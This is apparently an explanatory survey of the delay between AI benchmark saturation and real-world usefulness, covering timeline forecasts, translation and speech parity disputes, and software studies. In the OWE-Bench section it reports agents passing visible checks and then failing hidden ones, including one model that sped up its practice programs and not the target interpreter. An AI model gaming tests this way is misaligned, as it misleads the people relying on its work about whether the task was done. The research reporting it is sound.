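| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Some older models measure the interval in effective compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With Davidson's original settings, his model predicted general AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median settings give 2034.

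### Timing the world against a scenario

The AI 2027 scenario offers another way to project the date, because it describes 2025 to 2027 in enough detail to compare with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, a milestone it placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months.

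In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Using individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July, new data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. If the pace stayed at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 60%, which would mean early 2028.

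An average like this can hide the delay between benchmark progress and practical usefulness. The blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while the overall figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By these figures, AI was getting better at tests much faster than it was becoming useful to programmers, so the gap was wider than the scenario had assumed. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because the forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In the same grading, revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and one of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

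#### The revision of November 2026

Three months after the August update, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates again. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it reported that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

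All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder target than the automated coder, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They derived dates for it in several ways:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
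- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives February 2027.

The last method is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had such a large speed-up by that date. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, the model may be wrong, in which case the few runs that match are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

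According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR measured the pace of AI progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A doubled pace on such tests means AI will saturate the next benchmark sooner, but it doesn't show that the delay between saturation and matching humans at real-world work is shrinking as quickly. METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration does concern real research, but outsiders can't examine the evidence for it.

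The technology writer Naam reads the recent evidence the opposite way in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest. Both findings could be true, because the earlier one is about the pace on tests and Naam's is about daily work at one company.

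In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought forecasters who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team was among those surprised, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

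### Subtracting one survey date from another

Surveys and forecasting sites collect predicted dates for many milestones, some closer to a test and others closer to a job. Subtracting the date for a test-like milestone from the date for a job-like one seems to give the delay without a model.

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, and their median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. The 69-year interval is very hard to believe as a capability gap, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that did every task better than people could presumably do the occupations too. Slow adoption should not explain the difference either, since the researchers were asked when occupations *could* be automated.

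The wording of the questions probably explains much of it. The AI Futures Project notes that answers in the same survey depended heavily on whether respondents were given a year and asked for a probability or the reverse, and concludes that most of the experts had not thought deeply about the subject. The choice of forecasters matters too. A combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site, gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date for tasks. Taking the first date from a forecasting site and the second from a survey would therefore mostly measure how much the two groups disagree.

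Even when both dates come from the same careful people, the difference between two medians is not a forecast of the delay. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| | AI saturates the test | AI can do the job | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Second future | 2030 | 2042 | 12 years |
| Third future | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

One forecaster's median dates are 2030 for the test and 2041 for the job, a difference of 11 years, yet the same forecaster thinks the delay will probably be one year. Subtracting average dates would give the average delay, but forecasters seldom publish averages, and a date has no average if there is any chance that the event never happens.

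Forecasters can avoid subtracting one median date from another by asking about the delay directly, or by calculating it within each run of a simulation and then taking the median. The AI Futures Project calculates it within each run for the period after the automated coder. In December 2025, 26% of the runs with Lifland's settings went from there to superintelligence in under a year, and he raised this to 30% in his overall judgement. Two separate median dates don't provide enough information to calculate such a figure.

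### Cotra's predictions for 2026

All of these methods need someone to choose a threshold, a growth rate or a probability. Cotra's predictions for 2026 give some idea of how well an informed forecaster does this over a single year.

In January, the best 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February. By early March, seven weeks after her forecast, she expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. This was far above her earlier 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

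She had also chosen ten tasks in five areas. In each area she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. In August she reviewed them with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
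| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: not yet, but close | A festival-standard film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A text game as good as the best: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

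Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had done two of the easier ones, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI would progress in 2025. Because these two well-informed forecasts erred in opposite directions, it is hard to correct the next one by simply adding or subtracting time.

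Her results also vary by area. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, but the journal paper remained in doubt because several people told her that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write one. The birthday party puzzled her because AI seemed to have every ability needed to organise one, yet she knew of no case where it had done so from start to finish. She thought the wedding was far beyond current systems because of their poor reliability and judgement. Cotra picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes makes them easier for AI than most work.

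## What followed earlier saturations: images, speech, translation, driving and language tests

Forecasters can also study benchmarks on which AI matched people years ago. For each one, they can choose a piece of real work that the benchmark seemed to represent and find out when AI could do it. This method doesn't require guessing growth rates, but the choice of work affects the estimated delay as much as such a guess would.

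| Benchmark | Claim of human level | Harder standard | When AI met it | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2015: 4.5% error, against 5.1% for a person | Recognising objects in practical use as well as people do | Not yet, when last reported | Capability |
| Switchboard (phone calls) | October 2016: 5.8% of words wrong, against 5.9% | Calls between friends and family | Claimed in the same paper, rejected in March 2017 | Capability |
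| Chinese–English news | March 2018: 69.0 points, against 68.5 | Whole articles, judged by professionals | Not in 2018; for other language pairs, perhaps 2024 | Capability |
| English–Czech news | 2018: machine rated above the human translation | Original texts, judged in context | Not in 2019 | Capability |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | By about 2023 | Using language flexibly | Disputed | Unclear |

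### Images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In its best-known test, a system makes five guesses at each picture's category and is right if any of them matches. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes its system, in its full title, as "surpassing human-level performance" on this test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error rate of 4.5% for another system from the same year, compared with a human rate of 5.1%.

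The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person. Two annotators practised on a few hundred images, and the better one then labelled 1,500. The 95% interval for a sample that size runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a machine with 4.5% error was not clearly better than even that person. Untrained people do much worse. When AI Impacts staff and some friends tried the test, their median error was 19%, which AI had beaten in 2012 with 15.3%. The date when AI reached "human level" therefore differs by three years depending on whether it is compared with the trained annotator or with untrained people.

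Success on ImageNet did not carry over fully to practical use. AIhub reports that people still outperform object-recognition models in real applications, although the models do well on current datasets, including some that researchers designed to be hard for machines. The report is undated and may not describe the newest models. AIhub attributes the gap partly to the datasets, because nobody had measured how difficult their images were, and a model can score highly on a set of mostly easy ones.

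Medical images have a clearer practical standard, because a hospital can count missed cases. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The test used 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity, the share of true cases they caught, ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. With such a wide range, no single date can describe when AI learned to do this job. The study did not name the products, so a hospital could not use it to choose between them.

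### Speech

Microsoft's claim about speech concerned recordings of telephone calls. In the Switchboard recordings, two people who have just met discuss a topic they have been given. In the CallHome recordings, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared their system with professional transcribers:

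| Recordings | Machine error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| CallHome | 11.0% | 11.3% |

The difference on Switchboard is one word in a thousand, so the claim of parity depended on measuring the human error rate precisely. A second team found the human figures puzzling and hired its own transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that parity on Switchboard was attainable but had not yet been achieved. On CallHome, it calls parity "a distant dream". Machines had not become worse in the five months between the two papers, so the disagreement was about how accurately people transcribe speech.

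According to the second team, CallHome was harder for machines because almost all of the available training data resembled Switchboard, in which strangers kept to a topic, and speech recognition performed badly on conversations unlike its training data. CallHome was therefore the more informative test for anyone who wanted to transcribe ordinary conversation. A forecaster who measured the delay from the Switchboard result would have relied on the easier half of the data and a doubtful human baseline.

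### Translation: how a claim of parity came apart

The best-documented case began in March 2018, when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professionals. The evaluation used the 2017 test set from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems.

They counted the system as having reached parity if raters' scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human translations. Under this definition, anything that makes the evaluation less sensitive, such as careless raters, easy sentences or small samples, makes parity easier to reach.

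Hassan and colleagues took precautions against some of this. They collected three scores for every translation, repeated the evaluation on different samples, and excluded raters who failed to mark down deliberately damaged sentences. The raters were bilingual crowd workers. Each saw one Chinese sentence and one English version of it, without the rest of the article, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The average scores were:

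| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation ordered by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the test set | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

Microsoft ordered a new professional translation because the one supplied with the test set contained errors. If it had kept the supplied translation, the winner of the 2017 competition would have reached parity under the same definition a year earlier. The system that matched the professionals combined the output of nine models and was not available to the public. The products people could use scored 13 to 15 points lower.

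#### Text that was already a translation

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that only half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The organisers had translated the rest from English, so the system was translating those back into their original language. Translated text tends to be simpler, and in samples of equal length, the original Chinese sentences had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated ones.

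Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's ratings, separating sentences first written in Chinese from those first written in English. On the Chinese sentences, the human translation scored about five points out of 100 higher than the machine's, a statistically significant lead when those sentences were analysed alone. On the English ones, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. The claim therefore fails for news originally written in Chinese, even when Microsoft's raters judge each sentence in isolation.

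#### Professional raters

Toral and colleagues then ran a new evaluation with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. The raters ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence, and could see the Chinese sentences before and after it. A statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings turned the rankings into scores. For text first written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings put the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's. The gap in the researchers' rankings was 0.38 points, which was not statistically significant.

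The professionals also agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the others. Even the professionals often disagreed about which translation was better, so differences of this size are hard to detect with a few raters.

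#### Whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested how context affects judgments of human and machine translation. They recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience as raters and used only articles first written in Chinese. Each rater chose between a human and a machine translation, sometimes for single sentences in random order and sometimes for whole articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged meaning, while another saw only the English and judged how well it read.

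| Judged on | Shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When professionals compared the meaning of isolated sentences, they leaned towards the machine translation, though not significantly, so employing professionals was not enough to overturn the earlier result. When they saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

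Two examples show why. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", because it translated each sentence separately and had no way to keep a name consistent. In another article, a festival had a plausible name in one sentence and became the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence, in English, has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

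The experiment was small, with four raters in each condition, and its significance test treated ratings of the same text as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Better support came from a second language pair, English–Czech. At WMT in 2018, raters scored an English–Czech system above the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. The next year, WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document, and the same system did significantly worse than the human translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports that the human lead in standardised scores was 11% to 22% for isolated segments, 24% for segments shown in context and 39% for whole documents.

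#### How good was the human translation?

The 2020 paper also counted errors in 150 of the Chinese–English sentences. One of its authors, who is bilingual, did this without knowing which translation was which:

| | First professional translation | Second professional translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| With a wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
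| With missing meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| With words in the wrong order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

Microsoft ordered the first translation. The second came from another company, where an editor had polished the English and dropped some of the content. Raters who compared whole articles preferred the second translation to the machine's on meaning by only 50% to 41%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Whether the machine had "reached human level" therefore depended partly on which company's translation it was compared with.

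More than half of the better translator's sentences had at least one error. A forecaster who requires flawless translation from AI is therefore setting a higher standard than professional translators meet, and would predict too long a delay.

#### When the machines caught up

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined later WMT campaigns in which annotators had marked every error in both the machine translations and the human reference. The reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs from 2024. That year it ranked second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, while two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

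A reference translation can rank low because the machines were good or because the reference was bad. The one exception in the earlier years was Chinese–English in 2023, where the reference came 12th of 16. That reference was probably a poor translation, so the result is weak evidence that Microsoft's claim had finally come true. Annotators had found errors in 87% of its segments, compared with 30% for Hebrew–English in the same year. The English–Spanish result is more convincing, because seven others in the ranking beat a reference with errors in only 19% of its segments, the lowest share in any of the campaigns.

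The best systems therefore overtook ordinary human references by about 2024, six years after the claim of parity. Six years is a rough estimate of the capability gap, and it mixes language pairs, because none of the 2024 results is for Chinese–English. WMT has also made the task harder since. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes professional annotators, more complex source texts and documents of several paragraphs.

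It is hard to find an adoption lag in translation, because people started using machine translation before it reached parity with humans. Hassan and colleagues noted in 2018 that millions were already using it. Läubli and colleagues reported that by 2020 translators were doing many of their jobs by correcting machine output. Throughout this period, professionals still preferred human translations of whole articles.

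### Pronouns and general language use

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that grammar alone cannot resolve, so the reader needs to know something about the objects described. In "the ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder, but if "long" becomes "short", "it" means the van. Researchers expected this to be difficult for a machine, and a high score on such sentences appeared on a list of signs that general AI had arrived. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham says that models could do the easier tests of this kind by about the time of GPT-4.

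Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about what AI's mastery of Winograd schemas meant. Adamczewski thinks that if AI had stopped improving then, the world would have seen little effect. Burnham thinks it was a real sign that computers could handle language flexibly, and their inability to do so had been one of the main obstacles to making AI useful. He concedes that chess was a worse sign, because a computer's victory over Garry Kasparov did not lead to general AI.

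Both could be right about the schemas, since removing one obstacle helps only as much as the remaining ones allow. But resolving pronouns is not a job in itself, so the delay has no end point and the disagreement cannot be expressed in years.

### Choosing where the delay ends

Driving is a much more clearly defined job, but its end point is also hard to fix. Suppose, with invented dates, that a car first completes a test course without a driver in Year 1. A company sells driverless rides in one city in Year 12 and in twenty cities in Year 18. In Year 20, still no car can drive everywhere a licensed driver can. The delay is then 11 years, 17 years, or an unknown period longer than 19 years, depending on which end point is used.

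The six years between operating in one city and operating in twenty are also hard to classify. They are an adoption lag if the company spends them buying cars and applying for permits, but part of the capability gap if its cars cannot yet drive in snow. Both are probably true in different cities, and a date for "driverless taxis" would not separate them.

Someone who chooses the end point after seeing the results can make the delay almost as long or as short as they like. This objection partly applies to the translation re-tests. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk say they assumed professional translation was still better and designed an evaluation sensitive enough to show it. Their standard was sensible, because people read articles rather than shuffled sentences, but they set it in response to the claim. If the machine had also won on whole articles, critics could have moved on to novels or contracts.

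### What base rate do these cases support?

A forecaster would like to start from a base rate, the typical delay in past cases. The main statistical obstacle is that some cases are unfinished. Suppose AI has saturated six benchmarks, again invented. For three of them, it reached the real-world standard 2, 4 and 6 years after saturation. It saturated the other three 5, 8 and 11 years ago and is still short of the standard.

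The finished cases have an average delay of 4 years. That is too short as a guide, because a slow case can enter the average only once it is over. Counting each unfinished case at its present age raises the average to 6 years, which is still too short, since those delays are still growing. A standard correction assumes that an open case has the same chance of finishing in every year:

average delay = total years observed / number of finished cases = 36 / 3 = 12 years

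The answer has tripled without any new evidence. The assumption behind it may be wrong as well, particularly if AI is improving faster than it used to. A method that does not need the assumption, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the chance of lasting past each finishing time from the cases still open just before it:

chance of lasting more than 6 years = 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 44%

This puts the median at 6 years. The method gives no average, because the data contain nothing about how the slowest cases end.

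There are too few real cases for either method to help much. If translation is counted as finished after six years, and the harder standards for ImageNet and Switchboard were both still unmet in late 2026, the three cases cover about 28 years with one completion, which gives an average delay of 28 years. If AI had in fact met both of those standards within three years, the average would be at most 4 years.

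The best-known cases tend to be disappointments, which makes the typical delay look too long. The speech and translation claims are well documented because other researchers doubted them and ran new tests. If a system passes a benchmark and soon proves useful for the job, researchers have much less reason to publish a rebuttal, and the case is less likely to appear in a list like the one above. Dropping unfinished cases has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

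For speech and translation, the first claim of parity with humans depended on a favourable human baseline or a narrow form of the task, and other researchers showed this within about five months. A forecaster who sees a new claim of human-level performance should therefore check who the humans were and how much of the job the test covered before measuring the delay from that claim.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

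The nearest thing to a systematic dataset comes from AI Impacts, which has studied how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. Its page *Range of human performance* lists five tasks, and its study of ImageNet adds a sixth:

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
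| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The start and end points differ from row to row. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* begins with systems that were already close to experts, so the ten years it reports cover only the top of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that grew out of this work, had the same problem because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

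Some of the dates are also inferences. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which did not play in human tournaments. She places the end in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Three games prove little, so she adds a second argument. A version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. The arithmetic works if the odds multiply, as they do in chess ratings:

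(89/11) × (11/89) = 1, or even odds

These intervals track AI's progress on a single task from the level of weaker people to that of the best, so they end roughly where the delay after saturation begins. Board games have no further delay, because playing the game is the whole task. Four of the six rows are games, so the dataset contains hardly any information about the step from doing well on a test to doing a job.

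A benchmark's human score sometimes comes from people less skilled than those who do the work. AI that reaches this "human level" still has part of the human range to cross, and that part belongs to the capability gap. In translation, for example, Microsoft's 2018 system was already significantly better than the crowd-sourced, non-professional translations it was compared with, but the best systems needed roughly another six years to overtake the human references at WMT. Lifland and Jurkovic largely avoided this problem by setting their RE-Bench threshold near the level of the best human. They count the climb from average to expert before the starting date, so the gaps should not include any of it again.

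## Software: the gap measured directly

In translation, critics had to run new evaluations to check claims of human parity. Software allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run a benchmark's tests on a piece of AI-written code and then show the same code to the people who would maintain it. The task and the AI system are the same, so any difference in the results comes from the standard used to judge the code.

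### Passing the tests and getting merged

In most open-source projects, a programmer proposes a change through a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges it into the code or asks for corrections. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial based on this process, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the tests that the original programmers had written for their own solutions.

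The agent's code passed those tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one got the core of the task wrong. Apart from core errors, these faults were about as common in the runs that passed as in the runs that failed.

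METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had spent on a whole task. Four is a tiny sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with real maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and were much smaller than those in the earlier trial. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 previously.

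Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose work was as acceptable as the human solutions would score 100%. Even after this correction, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and the maintainers rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

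Some of the rejected code was merely clumsy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported bug. The gap depends heavily on the project (it was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest) and also on the model. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, test scores hardly changed, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

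METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one exception. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that good solutions fail the tests more often than that. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller. A bigger limitation is that each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a pull request after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects better prompting to fix many of the problems with their code.

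### From a difference in scores to a delay

Jurkovic's time-shift method can convert the 24-point gap into months. The method is to take the share of a recent model's work that reviewers accept, find the earlier model that first reached that share on tests alone, and count the months between the two models.

The most recent model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. It passed the tests on 63 of 95 problems, or 66%. Subtracting the average gap leaves an acceptance rate of about 42%. On tests alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 32% in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% in February 2025. A straight line between those two points crosses 42% in October 2024, which gives a delay of about 11 months.

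METR's figures allow two other versions of the calculation:

| Sonnet 4.5's result with maintainers | When tests alone showed that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| About 42% accepted, corrected for strict reviewers | October 2024 | 11 months |
| About 31% accepted, uncorrected | June 2024 | 15 months |
| 50% time horizon of 8 minutes | September 2024 | 12 to 13 months |

The second row holds AI to a standard that a third of the human solutions failed, so the first row is fairer. The third row uses METR's estimate that Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 50 minutes when judged by the tests but only 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers these horizons less stable than its usual ones, because most SWE-bench problems take people similar amounts of time.

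The first two rows assume that Sonnet 4.5's gap was equal to the average for all five models. All three rows can use only the models in the study, and the first and third also assume that test results rose smoothly between releases. Without the assumption of a smooth rise, the corrected figures show only that AI reached the level sometime between June 2024 and February 2025, so the delay was between 7 and 15 months. Jurkovic's lags for messier tasks were also 7 and 15 months. Two sets of tasks with different standards therefore both suggest a delay of about a year, although the exact match is a coincidence.

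The delay also depends on the model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 39 minutes when measured by the tests but only 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 4 minutes on the tests in June 2024, so GPT-5's delay was more than 13 months.

The delay may also be growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If both kept rising at these rates, the delay would grow by about two months for every ten points that acceptance rose. METR regards this as weak evidence because, when only record-setting models are included, the difference shrinks to 4 points a year and is no longer statistically significant.

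The one-year delay reflects only one difference between the benchmark and the job. Maintainers also decide which bugs to fix and how the project should develop, which neither the tests nor the reviews covered. But the delay is probably shorter than a year for a programmer who works alongside the AI and asks it for corrections, because the models in the study got only one try.

### Tests the AI cannot see

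In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and compared two sets of automatic tests, rather than tests with reviewers. They work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts, and had experts write 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. In each task, the AI can try out its work on some cases but is scored on hidden ones. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve.

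Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 54.6%. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare visible and hidden cases, the models scored 18 points higher on the visible ones. The difference was 20 points on the eight software tasks. On those, one attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. In one software task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs it had been given instead.

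The models underestimated this drop, predicting that their scores would fall by only 5.5 points on the hidden cases. In a follow-up on two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to check every change against the visible cases. Those agents became more cautious, but their hidden scores did not improve because the extra checks covered the same situations as before. The agents were much better at choosing among their own versions, and usually submitted one close to their best. So they could tell which version was better but not whether any version was good enough, and an employer would need them to judge the latter before leaving the work unsupervised.

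The gap averaged 11 points when the hidden cases resembled the visible ones and 24 points when they were designed to differ. Software that has to handle a new customer's data may often be closer to the second situation.

The gap may still amount to only a few months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 29% on the hidden cases, and by November Fable 5.2 had reached 55%. This rise of over 25 points in under three months is larger than the difference between visible and hidden cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.1, because Cole and colleagues used it and three other models to screen out tasks that AI already did well. The same screening makes all the scores a poor guide to ordinary engineering work.

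### Does AI save programmers time?

A solution that no maintainer would merge can still be a useful first draft. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested whether AI saves time in practice. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

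Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had expected a reduction of nearly 40%.

This is hard to reconcile with METR's review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code, which used tasks from two of the same projects. METR estimated that the 15 solutions it reviewed, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes on average to fix. The maintainers had needed 78 minutes to do a whole task themselves, so starting from the AI's attempt should have saved them almost half the time. But METR's reviewers could compare each attempt with the finished human solution. A developer at work has no such solution, and must also write the instructions, wait for the result and work out what is wrong with the code before fixing it.

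The result also depends on the kind of work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts this result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance developers with Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. Everyone in that trial did the same self-contained task, and Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. In field experiments, developers with Copilot completed 13% to 22% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and about 8% more at Accenture. These gains fall between the results of the two trials, but the field experiments counted pull requests without measuring how useful the changes were.

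METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial: 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

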